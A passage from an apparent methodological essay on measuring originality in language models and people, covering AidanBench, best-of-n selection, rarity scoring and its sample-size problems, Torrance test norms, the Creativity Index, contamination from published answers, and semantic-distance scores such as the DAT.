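One alternative to fixing the number of answers is to measure it. In McLaughlin, Uppuluri and Campbell's *AidanBench* (2024), a model answers an open question, such as how to use a brick and a blanket, in one brief sentence. The program then shows the model its earlier answers and prompts it for another, repeating this until an answer fails. In the benchmark's public code, *Aidan-Bench*, an answer fails if an LLM judge rates its coherence 3 or lower out of 10, or if its semantic distance from the most similar earlier answer is below 0.1. The score is the sum of these distances over all answers and questions.

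This score is a sum, so it has the weakness shown by the formula above. A model that gives 20 answers, each at a distance of 0.5 from its closest earlier answer, scores about 10. A model that gives 60 answers at a distance of 0.2 scores about 12, although its ideas are much more alike. The problem is worse for questions with infinitely many correct answers, such as one that asks for a real number greater than π but less than 4. A model can raise its score without being original by answering 3.2, 3.21, 3.22 and so on, for as long as the embedding model rates each new number as different enough.

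AidanBench mainly measures how long a model can go without repeating itself or becoming incoherent. Its developers say it rewards reliability, attention to context and instruction following as well as creativity. In their early results, Mistral Large 2 scored 25% above the runner-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scores correlated at only 0.188 with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The developers took this weak correlation as a sign that they had captured something other benchmarks miss. They may be right, but the correlation would also be weak if the benchmark only measured how long a model can keep producing acceptable answers.

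*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to 155 scientific questions, including a request for a soup recipe that can teach Newton's laws. The score is the number of valid answers, with no upper limit, so that strong models would not bunch together at the top. Without a limit, however, a few questions can dominate the average. The strongest models gave very long lists for some questions and short ones for others, and the long lists accounted for a large part of their higher average.

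Scores also rose when models reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, averaged about 19 answers without extended reasoning and between 32 and 36 with it. Mathur and colleagues interpret this as greater creativity. They also mention a simpler mechanism, that a reasoning model can generate several ideas and discard the incoherent or repetitive ones before replying. Because an incoherent or repetitive answer ends the test, a model that checks its drafts will last longer even if its ideas are no better.

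#### Picking the best of many

A reasoning model that privately writes several drafts and keeps the best is doing what many benchmarks and products do openly. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, analyses the best of *n* independent tries. If one try has a probability F of being no better than some level of quality, the chance that all *n* tries are no better than that level is Fⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. The best idea therefore tends to improve with every extra try, even though the model stays the same. A model whose ideas are original 5% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one original idea in forty tries, while a model whose ideas are original 10% of the time has a 65% chance in ten tries.

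The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and for language models they often aren't. The model that named "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists would gain little from a forty-first list. The effect of *n* therefore differs from model to model, which makes it harder to correct for afterwards.

Ranking models by their best answers can also change the order. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Grok 4.1 produced 66 of the responses in the top 1% for originality and Gemini 3 Pro produced 35, although Gemini's average was higher. A laboratory that keeps the best of a hundred attempts might reasonably prefer Grok, while one that uses the first answer should prefer Gemini.

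Using a benchmark's own marks to choose the best answer introduces a further error. If a model's ideas are all equally original and the marks contain random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of ten marks will exceed the true value by about 0.77 points on average, and the highest of forty by about 1.08. Top-two scoring avoided this problem because the students circled their favourites before anyone rated them. A model can likewise name its best three ideas before they are marked, although its score will then depend partly on how well it picks them.

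One of Mathur and colleagues' experiments illustrates how selection complicates a comparison. At each step, five models each proposed an idea, and a sixth call to a model picked the most promising one. This combination beat each model working alone. Part of the gain must be due to cooperation or to the mixture of models, because a simpler version, in which one of five strong models wrote each new idea without any selection, also beat each model working alone. How much the selection added is unclear, because the experiment didn't test a single model choosing among five of its own ideas.

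The same caution applies to comparisons between models and people. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), ChatGPT-4o and 81 students listed uses for a shoe and a fork, and the model gave 43.8 ideas on average to the students' 15.6. Its mean originality was 1.99, against 2.11 for the more original half of the students. Aggregating by originality peaks instead of the mean nearly tripled the gap, with scores of 2.25 and 2.59. The model scored lower on both measures despite giving almost three times as many ideas, but the comparison favored those students because they were selected for the originality of their own answers.

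*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) has a better design. For each of 481 lists of uses for a brick or a knife that people had written, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write a list with the same number of uses, so neither side got more chances than the other. An additional comparison with 66 models did not match the number of uses. Each model wrote ten, while the people's lists for the brick averaged about seven.

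### When the answers are longer

Even when the number of answers is fixed, their length can vary. Asked for uses of a shoe, one model proposed a portable zen garden, then explained how to fill the shoe with fine sand, add pebbles and make a rake from toothpicks. A student would probably have written only "zen garden". The Torrance tradition treats the extra detail as elaboration, a separate quality, so it should not also raise the originality score.

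Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, measured how much elaboration affects automatic originality scores. They used the 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork from the experiment with the 81 students, and scored each one twice, first in full and then cut down to its core idea. The automatic scorers were ChatGPT-4o itself and two systems trained on human ratings of AUT answers, OCSAI and CLAUS. The table gives the average scores for ChatGPT-4o's ideas and for those of the more original half of the students.

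| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o, full | ChatGPT-4o, core idea | Students, full | Students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 |

All three scorers gave the model higher scores than the students on the full answers but lower scores on the core ideas, though OCSAI's small difference on the core ideas just missed statistical significance. The change was largest when ChatGPT-4o scored its own ideas, which lost 1.43 points after the researchers removed the detail.

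Length did not account for the model's whole lead. The table again shows only the upper half of the students, and OCSAI gave the lower half's core ideas only 2.46. A typical student therefore scored about 2.63, still below the model's 2.77. In an earlier study, Arora and colleagues also found that OCSAI scored models' core ideas higher than students'. The two studies look contradictory mainly because one compared the model with all the students and the other with only the best of them. No one rated the shortened answers by hand, so it is unclear whether human raters reward length in the same way.

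The plastic-bottle experiment adjusted scores for length statistically. The correlation between an idea's length and its originality score was about 0.35 overall, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the longest ideas, averaging 125 characters. When the researchers removed the part of each score that length predicted, Gemini stayed first, but the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B rose from sixth to third. Such an adjustment can remove too much, because some original ideas need more words. Shortening answers has the same drawback. For example, one of the more original students suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill, which becomes quite ordinary if shortened to "bridge".

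Longer answers don't always score higher. When answers are scored by semantic distance, the number of words alone can change the score, in a direction that depends on how the scorer combines the words. A simple scorer adds up the embeddings of the words in an answer and measures the distance between the total and the object. Suppose every word in an answer has a similarity of 0.2 to "brick" and 0.1 to each of the other words. A one-word answer is then 0.80 from "brick", a four-word answer 0.65, and a nine-word answer 0.55. This happens because the parts of the embeddings unrelated to "brick" point in different directions and partly cancel out, while the small part they share with "brick" adds up. The nine-word answer gets the lowest originality score even though none of its words is closer to "brick" than the words in the shorter answers.

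Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty removed filler words such as "the" and "an" before they computed distances, which cuts some of the unwanted length. They also multiplied the embeddings instead of adding them, so the figures above would not apply to their scores. Two studies that report semantic distance may therefore treat a long answer quite differently.

### A rule for both

The simplest solution is to set the number and length of answers in the prompt, with the same limits for every model and person. For example, a benchmark could ask for exactly ten uses for a brick, each in no more than twelve words. It could also score only the first seven valid answers, as the DAT does, and give each missing answer the lowest mark so that a model cannot raise its average by stopping early. Scoring the same positions in each list matters because people's later ideas are usually more original than their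 first few.

Barbot would go further and ask for a single idea for each of about twenty different objects. This removes differences in fluency and makes the result less dependent on any one object. His critics reply that people then no longer build on their earlier ideas, which open-ended tests are partly meant to elicit. That loss probably matters little for a claim about a model's typical answer, but lists of ten would be better for a claim about sustained brainstorming.

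The claim should determine how the marks are combined. If the claim is about typical answers, the average is enough, and it uses every mark. If it is about a model's best work, the model should pick three of its ten answers before any scoring, since three was the minimum in Saretzki and colleagues' study. When everyone gives the same number of answers, a summed score adds nothing because it ranks them exactly as the average does.

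Even when a benchmark fixes the number and length of answers, a system can write many drafts and reason at length before submitting them. Benchmark reports should therefore state how many drafts each system wrote per submitted answer and how much reasoning text it generated. If systems differ greatly in either, researchers should compare them using the same number of drafts and amount of reasoning text before calling one more creative. When existing data contain lists of different lengths, researchers can draw the same number of answers at random from each list, repeat this many times, and average the results.

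A length limit needs checking as well, because models interpret instructions to be brief differently. The plastic-bottle prompts asked for "short, one-line ideas", but Gemini's still ran to 125 characters. Limits on form can also affect content. When the same researchers banned titles and colons, the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points. Twelve words are enough to describe a fork used as a bridge in an anthill, but not the sand, pebbles and toothpick rake. Running a benchmark with two different word limits would show whether the ranking changes.

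## Scoring originality by rarity, and how the reference sample ages

Once everyone gives the same number of answers at about the same length, a scorer has to decide which answers are original. The oldest method is to count how many other people had the same idea, as in the rubber-band example. This fits the everyday meaning of originality, since an idea that half the group had is hardly original. But the score depends on who was in the sample, how many people it included, and what year they answered.

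### From a list of answers to a score

Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, give an example in which four people list uses for a knife. The scorer pools the answers, merges those that mean the same thing, and calculates the share of the group that gave each one. An answer's weight is 1 minus that share, so rarer answers weigh more.

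| Use for a knife | Given by | Share of the group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dart | Persons 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screwdriver | Persons 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stirring coffee | Persons 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cake server | Person 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Person 4's average is (0 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.42. Persons 1 and 3 each get 0.33, and person 2 gets 0.25. Under Wallach and Kogan's uniqueness rule, only person 4 would score, with one point for the cake server. Nobody would score under Runco's 5% cutoff, because one person is 25% of the group.

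These rules can give the same answers quite different scores. The online supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* scores an imaginary person's uses for a cardboard box against a sample of 143 people. Seven of the 143 suggested a lampshade (4.9%), and only one suggested punching holes in the box to make a sieve (0.7%). Weighting by share barely separates the two, at 0.95 for the lampshade and 0.99 for the sieve. The uniqueness rule gives the sieve one point and the lampshade none. A graded scheme by the psychologist Arthur Cropley gives the sieve four points and the lampshade two. If one more person had suggested a lampshade, its share would have risen to 5.6% and its score under Cropley's scheme would have dropped to one.

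None of these rules measures whether an idea is good. The supplement's imaginary list also includes "feed the box to your car", which is surely rare, and the scorer has to exclude it by hand.

Merging takes judgment too. Silvia and colleagues ask whether "make a brick path" is the same answer as "make a brick sidewalk". Even this easy decision can change the scores. If four people in a hundred write "path" and another four write "sidewalk", both answers pass a 5% rule when scored separately, but the merged answer reaches 8% and fails. Silvia and colleagues add that studies often leave such decisions to one person, so nobody can estimate how much another scorer would have changed the results. Forthmann and colleagues had their first author do all the merging, for example treating drinking milk and drinking juice as the same use for a cup, but they recommend using at least two people.

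### How many people a rarity score needs

The share of a small group that gives an answer is only an estimate of how common the answer is among people generally. Suppose 2% of people would think of one use for a rope and 0.2% would think of another. In a group of 50, a person who gives the more common answer has a 37% chance of being the only one to give it (0.98⁴⁹), and a person who gives the rarer answer has a 91% chance. Both answers may well look unique, although one is ten times as common as the other.

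Forthmann and colleagues measured how much this uncertainty matters. They reanalyzed data from 202 people, mostly students, who had two and a half minutes each to list uncommon and creative uses for a paperclip, a garbage bag and a rope. Merging reduced the 4,656 answers to 900 distinct ones, of which 379 were each given by only one person.

Test theory normally concerns how precisely a set of questions measures people. Here the researchers turned this around and asked how precisely a set of people measures the commonness of an answer. In their model, the probability that person *v* gives answer *i* is

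P = exp(bᵢ + θᵥ) / (1 + exp(bᵢ + θᵥ))

where bᵢ is how readily the answer comes to people in general and θᵥ is how productive the person is. The reliability of the b values is 1 − SE²/s², where SE² is the average squared error of the estimates and s² is how much the estimates vary from answer to answer. For the paperclip these were 0.32 and 0.95, which gives a reliability of 0.66. The garbage bag came out at 0.62 and the rope at 0.67. So about a third of the apparent differences in how common the answers were came from error.

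The figure was 0.97 or 0.98 for the most common uses but only about 0.50 for uses that only one person gave. The rarity of the highest-scoring answers is therefore the least certain, and the people with the most original lists get the least reliable scores. The model also predicted fewer one-person answers than there were, so its estimates for them deserve some caution.

To see what smaller studies would have found, the researchers drew groups of 50, 100 and 150 people from the data, 100 times for each size, and averaged the reliabilities.

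| People in the sample | Paperclip | Garbage bag | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| All (about 200) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

They estimate by extrapolation that a reliability above 0.80 would take 300 to 400 people. Wallach and Kogan had 151, and some studies have used 30 or fewer. The garbage bag did worst because people found the largest number of different uses for it, which spread the same number of people over more answers. Questions with more possible answers, such as what would happen if nobody needed to sleep, probably need even larger samples.

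The supplement on the cardboard box uses a different method and reaches a sample size of a similar order of magnitude. If 2% of a sample gave an answer, the sample must include at least 200 people before a scorer can be reasonably confident that the true share is below 5%. An 80% chance of showing this requires 259 people. Both figures are for one answer, and a scorer has to make the same decision for hundreds of answers.

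### The large-sample penalty and Torrance's lists

Testing more people makes the shares more precise but creates a different problem for the uniqueness rule. If 1% of people think of a use, someone who gives it has a 75% chance of being the only one in a group of 30, a 22% chance in a group of 151, and less than one chance in 20,000 in a group of 1,000. The same answer therefore almost certainly scores nothing in the largest group. Silvia and colleagues call this the large-sample penalty.

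A percentage threshold mostly avoids the penalty in large groups, because the observed share is close to the true share. It doesn't help in small groups. Among 30 people, one person is 3.3% and two are 6.7%, so a 5% rule counts only unique answers, just as the uniqueness rule does. With 20 people or fewer, no answer can fall below 5%, because one person is already at least 5% of the group.

Torrance scored originality against a list of common answers in his scoring guide, instead of against the other people taking the test. An answer earns a point if it is not on the list. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) shows a drawing in which a child has turned an incomplete figure into a flower. It gets no point because many children draw a flower there. Silvia and colleagues describe this as rewarding answers that are "not unoriginal",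 and they credit Torrance's approach with avoiding the large-sample penalty. A psychologist can score a single child, and the same drawing earns the same score whether ten children or ten thousand take the test.

### What happens when the list gets old

The answers people commonly give change over time, which changes what a given score means. Test publishers usually respond to this norm shift by renorming, which means testing a new sample and recalculating how raw scores compare with the average. *The Creativity Crisis* (Kim, 2011) reports that the Torrance Tests came out in 1966 with norms from 3,150 people and were renormed in 1974, 1984, 1990, 1998 and 2008. The prompts stayed the same throughout. The largest set of norms, from 1990, covered 88,355 people.

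The scoring rules changed once, in 1984, for everything except fluency. The average originality score on the figural form was 29.15 in 1974 and 12.51 in 1984. These averages can't be compared because they come from different rules, so the drop doesn't show that American children became less original.

Since 1984 the opposite problem has arisen. Kim reports that the 1998 and 2008 samples were both scored with the 1984 list of common answers, although Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues write that the tests get new norms every ten years to account for differences between cultures and generations. One activity on the figural form gives children pages of parallel lines to turn into pictures. A child in 2011 who drew an iPod or a cell phone would have earned originality points because neither was on the list, though Kim says both were common responses by then.

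The list can also be wrong in the other direction. A drawing that was popular in 1984 still earns nothing, even if almost nobody makes it now. The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the list consists of the most popular answers from 1984. As habits drift in any direction, it covers less of what children draw, and the average score goes up.

New norms remove that rise from the published results by resetting the average, so a typical child again looks typical. They don't fix the cause, so a child who drew a phone still gets the same point as a child who drew something nobody else in the country thought of.

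### The creativity crisis

Kim used the norming data to ask whether Americans were becoming less creative. She compared raw scores on the figural form from all six samples, 272,599 people in total, because converted scores are already adjusted for each sample's average. She concluded that creative thinking had declined since 1990, most of all among children from kindergarten to third grade, while IQ scores rose. According to William & Mary, where she taught, *Newsweek* ran a cover story on the finding before her paper was published.

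| Year | Fluency | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 21.56 | 14.69 | 6.81 |
| 1998 | 20.55 | 14.14 | 6.37 |
| 2008 | 20.05 | 14.25 | 5.34 |

The originality scores are weak evidence of a crisis. The average fell by 0.44 points, about 0.07 of a standard deviation, between 1990 and 2008, and it rose very slightly after 1998. Among seventh and eighth graders, it rose over the whole period. Some of these differences are statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in samples of more than 50,000 people.

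Kim argues that the old list must have inflated the later scores, so true originality fell further than the table shows. She is probably right that the scores were inflated, but we can't tell from the averages by how much. To find out, somebody would have to rescore drawings from 1990 and 2008, each against a list made from that year's answers.

Originality on the Torrance Tests is also a sum, so it falls when children draw less. Fluency dropped by 7% over the same years and originality by only 3%, so originality points per drawing rose from 0.68 in 1990 to 0.71 in 2008. This ratio is rough because originality includes one picture that fluency leaves out. Still, it suggests that the drawings either became slightly more original or were scored against a more outdated list of common responses, and these data aren't enough to determine which.

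Elaboration fell much more, by over half a standard deviation between 1998 and 2008 alone, and every age group lost at least a full standard deviation between 1984 and 2008. An outdated list of common answers can't explain this drop. A change in who took the test might, and we can't rule that out because the publisher released no information about how it chose the samples or about their demographics.

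Barbot and Said‐Metwaly (2020), in *Is There Really a Creativity Crisis?*, trace the popular belief that creativity has declined across generations to Kim's analysis, and dispute it in a critical review and meta-analysis. Kim (2021), in *Creativity Crisis Update*, extended the data to 2017 and reported that the declines had continued, especially in imagination and among young children. Judging by the published averages, later samples seem to have drawn fewer pictures with less detail, but a 1984 list cannot show that Americans became less original.

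### Whose answers count when the test-taker is a model

In the knife example, each person counted at most once toward an answer's share, but researchers can ask a language model the same question many times. Suppose they ask 20 models for one unusual use for a brick, 50 times each, and pool the 1,000 answers. One model answers "grind it up to make red paint" 49 times, and no other model gives this answer. It makes up 4.9% of the pool, so under a 5% rule all 49 copies earn a point for originality.

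The result also depends on which other models are in the pool. With ten models instead of twenty, paint would be 9.8% of the answers and earn no points. Even with twenty, it would earn no points if three of the others were close relatives of the first model and gave that answer equally often, because its share would then be 19.6%.

Counting models instead of answers doesn't fix the rule. With 20 models, an answer that only one of them gives is already at 5%, so no answer could pass. Fifty answers from one model are good evidence about that model but almost none about how common an answer is among models. The pool of 1,000 answers therefore has only 20 sources, and fewer if several of the models learned from the same text. The sample sizes that Forthmann and colleagues recommend are even harder to reach, because they assume separate people, and 300 unrelated language models probably don't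 exist.

Researchers can recruit 400 people, though, and a human sample is appropriate for testing the claim that a model comes up with ideas most people wouldn't have. It doesn't show that the ideas are unusual for a model. Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers resemble each other more than people's do, so an answer that is rare among people can still be common among chatbots. A company that wants its slogans to stand out from those its competitors get from other chatbots would care more about rarity among chatbots than among people.

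A benchmark can therefore report two shares for each answer, one among people and one among the other models, both excluding the model's own answers. In the brick example, the paint answer's share among the other models is 0 out of 950, which is accurate and useful. The model gives that answer 49 times out of 50, and this repetition needs a separate number.

The pool of models ages as Torrance's list did. If the benchmark keeps adding new models, the scores of old ones change although their answers haven't. If it freezes the pool, a model released two years later may earn points just because it learned from newer text.

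### The web as a reference sample

The Creativity Index uses the web as its reference sample. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) start with a minimum length, such as five words, and count a word in a text as new if it isn't part of any run of at least that length that appears in the sample. They calculate the share of new words, repeat this for longer minimum lengths, and add up the shares.

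Suppose a 20-word sentence contains a run of eight words and a separate run of five that both appear on the web. If a run needs at least five words to count as a match, 13 words are matched and 35% are new. If the minimum is six, seven or eight, only the eight-word run counts, and 60% are new. If it is nine or more, every word is new.

Lu and colleagues compared texts against RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. When they counted only exact matches, published human writing scored 52% higher than language models' writing for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102%.

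A text that is in the collection would score zero, so Lu and colleagues removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the human texts under test. Model output has the opposite problem, because a model's training text may be newer than the collection. RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's training cutoff, and OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on private data. If a phrase spread across the web during those two years, the index would count it as GPT-4's invention. Lu and colleagues therefore had three newer models continue 150,000 sentences and scored GPT-4 against that text instead of RedPajama. Human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's against this new collection.

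That is a sensible fix, but the comparison now measures how far a text differs from what other models write, which gives a human novelist an obvious advantage.

An out-of-date collection might also inflate some human writers' scores. Classic literature scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023. Lu and colleagues suggest that this reflects its complex themes, literary technique and rich language. A simpler possibility is that few people on today's web write in English as old as Dickens's, which would explain part of the difference.

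*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of collection matters by scoring the same film and story plots against samples of two standard collections, the Pile and Dolma. It averaged the shares instead of adding them. With a minimum run of five words, human-written plots scored 0.65 against the Pile and 0.48 against Dolma, while model-written plots scored 0.47 and 0.26. So a model's plots checked against the Pile would look about as original as people's plots checked against Dolma.

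The range of minimum lengths matters as well. The imaginary 20-word sentence averages 0.52 over minimum lengths of five to seven and 0.74 over five to eleven. The lead of human-written plots over model-written ones on the Pile shrank from 0.18 to 0.05 when the researchers extended the range from five words alone to five through eleven. Two studies can therefore report Creativity Index scores that aren't comparable.

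Even with those choices fixed, the index can miss new ideas. In the same study, it gave nearly identical scores to unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 and 0.75), and the same score to accepted and rejected research papers (0.71). Tutone and colleagues found that the index correlated at only 0.07 with people's ratings of the creativity of short stories.

### When the answers are in the training data

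Rarity scoring assumes that the test-taker is making up the answer, but a model might have read it. The supplement on the cardboard box is free online and shows the score for every answer. Only one person in the sample suggested using the box to measure a room, and the imaginary rater gives that answer five out of five. Forthmann and colleagues put their raw data in a public repository, so anyone can look up the hundreds of uses for a paperclip, a garbage bag or a rope that were each given by only one person. Sharing data is good scientific practice, but it also gives a model trained on those files many high-scoring answers to repeat. Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on them, because most developers don't publish their training text.

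Leaked answers do more damage to an originality test than to an arithmetic exam. A leaked answer to a sum is still correct, although it no longer shows that the student can add. A copied idea isn't original even in Boden's weaker sense of being new to whoever gives it, and the scorer can't tell from the text that it was copied.

Publishing an originality test arguably defeats its purpose. Other researchers need the items, answers and scoring rule to check and reuse the test, but publication also lets models learn the best answers. Suppose that one person in 200 once thought of measuring a room with a box, and that 15 out of 20 current models now suggest it. The answer's share of the old human sample is 0.5%, so a model that only recalls it earns full marks. If the answer is instead scored against a new sample of models, it is one of the most common, and a model that thought of it unaided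 would get no marks.

The argument is strongest for specific answers. Knowing only the question does less harm, since many people who have heard of the brick test still can't think of many uses for a brick. Knowing answers that work for many objects falls in between and is harder to classify. Nearly any object can become a planter, a lamp or a percussion instrument, and a model that has read thousands of answers may learn to suggest these uses for objects it has never seen in a test. People who practice brainstorming learn to do the same, so it seems wrong to call this cheating. But these uses will look rare only if the reference sample consists of people who haven't practiced.

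Chatbots can contaminate human samples too. Suppose 300 people list uses for a shoe online, 60 of them ask a chatbot, and the chatbot suggests a miniature greenhouse to half of those 60. Thirty people, or 10% of the sample, then give an answer that no unaided person gave, and any model that gives it fails the 5% rule. A sample collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 avoids this problem but gets older every year.

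Screening the answers with a detector of machine-written text is risky. Lu and colleagues propose using the Creativity Index as a detector because human writing scores higher on it, and in five of six kinds of text it beat the best trained detector they compared it with. But if researchers used it to clean a human sample, they would also remove the people who write the most ordinary prose, and the remaining sample would look more original than people in general are.

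### Secret items with an expiry date

Testers can write new items, keep them secret, date them, and retire them after use. This deals well with memorized answers, because a model cannot recall scored answers to a question that nobody has asked before. Each new object needs its own reference sample, but the work is moderate because one group can supply several. If 400 people spend two and a half minutes on each of ten objects, they need 25 minutes each, or about 167 hours in total. The session should be supervised so that the testers don't collect chatbot answers again.

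Test items are hard to keep secret once testing starts. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the testers have to send the items there, so it is safer to treat an item as known after its first use. Other researchers also can't inspect a secret test. Testers can solve this by publishing each set of items with all its answers when they retire it, provided that nobody keeps using the old set to rank new models.

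Scores from different years are also hard to compare when the questions differ. Responding to a similar worry about human tests, Silvia and colleagues point out that psychometricians have long known how to place scores from different sets of questions on one scale. They give the example of the Graduate Record Examination, on which two people can receive the same score after answering different questions. A creativity benchmark could do something similar by giving the same group of models both the old and the new items in the same week. The two human reference samples would also have to come from the same kind of people, or a difference between the samples would be mistaken for a difference between the models.

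Researchers can also use new items to estimate how much exposure has distorted scores on the old ones. Suppose a model trained before a set of items came out averages 3.2 on those items and 3.1 on new, secret ones, while a later model averages 3.9 and 3.3. The later model scores 0.6 points higher on the published items than on the secret ones. The earlier model also scored 0.1 higher on the published items, so exposure probably accounts for about 0.5 points of the later model's gap. The later model's real improvement over the earlier one is then closer to 0.2 points than to 0.7.

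The estimate doesn't cover answers such as planters and lamps, which would raise the later model's score on old and new items alike. Keeping items secret cannot prevent that, because the form of the question has been public since Guilford. The argument that publication is self-defeating seems correct, at least for models, when the test is fixed, like the figural Torrance form, whose prompts have not changed since 1966. It is much weaker for a test whose items and reference sample are both a few weeks old.

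## Scoring originality by semantic distance

A rarity score depends on who else took the test and when. Olson and colleagues mention that using a paper clip to change the smart card in a phone went from a rare answer to one of the most common within a decade. Semantic distance seems to avoid this problem. A computer calculates the distance between words from a fixed table of numbers, so the same answer earns the same score in any group and any year. The scoring is also free and instant, which explains much of its appeal for testing language models.

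### From text to a number

Programs that build embeddings process billions of words of text to measure which words share contexts, as "hammer" does with "nail" but seldom with "tissue". GloVe, which Olson and colleagues used, works from counts of how often words occur together in text from web pages. Word2vec learns by predicting a word from its neighbours. Both produce an embedding for each word, a list of a few hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction.

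The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine, and the DAT score is 100 times the average distance over all pairs of words:

DAT = 100 × mean of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs i, j

Suppose someone names only three words, and the cosine similarities of the three pairs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, their mean is 0.8, and the score is 80.

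The real test uses the first seven valid nouns, which form 21 pairs. In the list that scored 95, "tickets" and "prickle" were 114 points apart, so their cosine was slightly negative. In the average list, "bag" and "shoes" were only 50 apart, which lowered its score. The theoretical maximum is 200, but people usually score between 65 and 90 and almost never above 100. Scores below 50 often come from people who misread the instructions and named opposites, such as "day" and "night". Opposites score badly because people use them in similar sentences.

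### The evidence from people

Two theories explain why the DAT might measure creativity. In one, creative people reach remote ideas in memory more easily, and in the other, they are better at suppressing obvious ones. Either ability would help someone who has just written "cat" avoid writing "dog" next.

In Olson and colleagues' first two samples, scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) correlated with originality and flexibility on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) at between 0.32 and 0.51, with correlations above 0.35 only among hand-screened participants. In a later study of about 355 people, the correlation with originality fell to 0.13. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of so short a test, which asked for a single use for each of two objects. They are probably right, since two answers are too few to measure a person's originality well.

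These results also depend on how people took the test. According to *Frequently asked questions*, a page on the DAT's website, test-takers can distort their scores by choosing exceptionally rare words, or words that rhyme or start with the same letter. The researchers therefore usually set a four-minute limit and exclude overly specific words. They also usually count only the first attempt, because people can raise their scores more easily after seeing the distances between their words. The page describes the DAT as measuring "only a sliver" of creativity.

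#### Scoring uses for a brick

Researchers also apply semantic distance to the AUT by measuring how far an answer is from the object. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) introduced and tested a common tool for this, a free website called SemDis. SemDis combines five sets of embeddings built from sources that include web pages, film subtitles, news stories and school textbooks.

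Scoring an answer of several words requires combining the word embeddings into one. Beaty and Johnson's scores correlated with human creativity ratings at −0.37 when they added the embeddings and at 0.91 when they multiplied them. Multiplication raised the scores of longer answers, which the raters also preferred, so length probably accounts for part of the agreement. The correlation was 0.75 in their second study and 0.45 in their third. These figures are estimates with measurement error removed. In the first study, scores from a single set of embeddings never correlated above 0.57 with any one rater's scores for the same object.

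Their fourth study shows more clearly what semantic distance measures. People thought of a creative verb to go with a given noun, and raters judged each verb's novelty, appropriateness and creativity. The table gives the correlations between those ratings and semantic distance in two samples.

| Rating | Sample 1 (62 people) | Sample 2 (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.73 |
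| Appropriateness | −0.81 | −0.93 |

Distance therefore tracks novelty well, but the people whose verbs were most distant also gave the least fitting ones. Beaty and Johnson cite an earlier finding by Heinen and Johnson that explains why distance still works as a measure of creativity in people. Distance was lowest when people gave common verbs, higher when they tried to be creative, and highest when they answered at random. People who try to be creative avoid nonsense without being told to. Using distance to measure creativity depends on this restraint, which a computer program may not have.

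### Random nouns and a greedy program

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) drew nouns at random from WordNet, a dictionary database of English, and scored the lists as DAT answers. The random lists beat most people and most of the models. Chen and Ding did not think this invalidated the test, partly because the models responded to instructions, giving more closely related nouns when asked simply for ten nouns than when asked for random or unrelated ones. That is good evidence that the models understood the task, but it doesn't show that a higher score means more creativity.

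Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, made comparison with random lists their central test. They collected 500 lists at each of up to three temperatures from 15 models, the newest from the first half of 2025, and compared them with 500 lists of random WordNet nouns. They computed distances with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model designed for whole sentences. No model had a higher average distance than the random nouns at any temperature.

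The same researchers then told each model to maximise its DAT score, without explaining how the scoring works. This raised the average for most models. They call this a second baseline without creativity, since the model is optimising its score rather than doing the task. That description is debatable, because a model that learned about the test in training will treat the new prompt as a request for very different words, which the ordinary instructions already ask for. The result still shows that scores depend on how much a model learned about the test and whether the prompt elicits that information.

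Schapiro and colleagues' word-picking program, which scored 94.1, starts with one random noun. It then searches about 42,000 nouns for the one with the lowest average cosine to the words already on the list, adds it, and repeats. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step and never reconsiders. The program's average over 120 runs was 13 points higher than the 55 models' average, a gap of more than four times the standard deviation of the models' scores. The gap to the human average is less exact because the program's and models' scores average three sets of embeddings, while the human scores come from GloVe alone. Olson and colleagues published people's scores without their words.

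### Why this is more than a problem with the ranking

Programs that generate random nouns weaken the inference from a model's score to its creativity, even if they are left out of the ranking.

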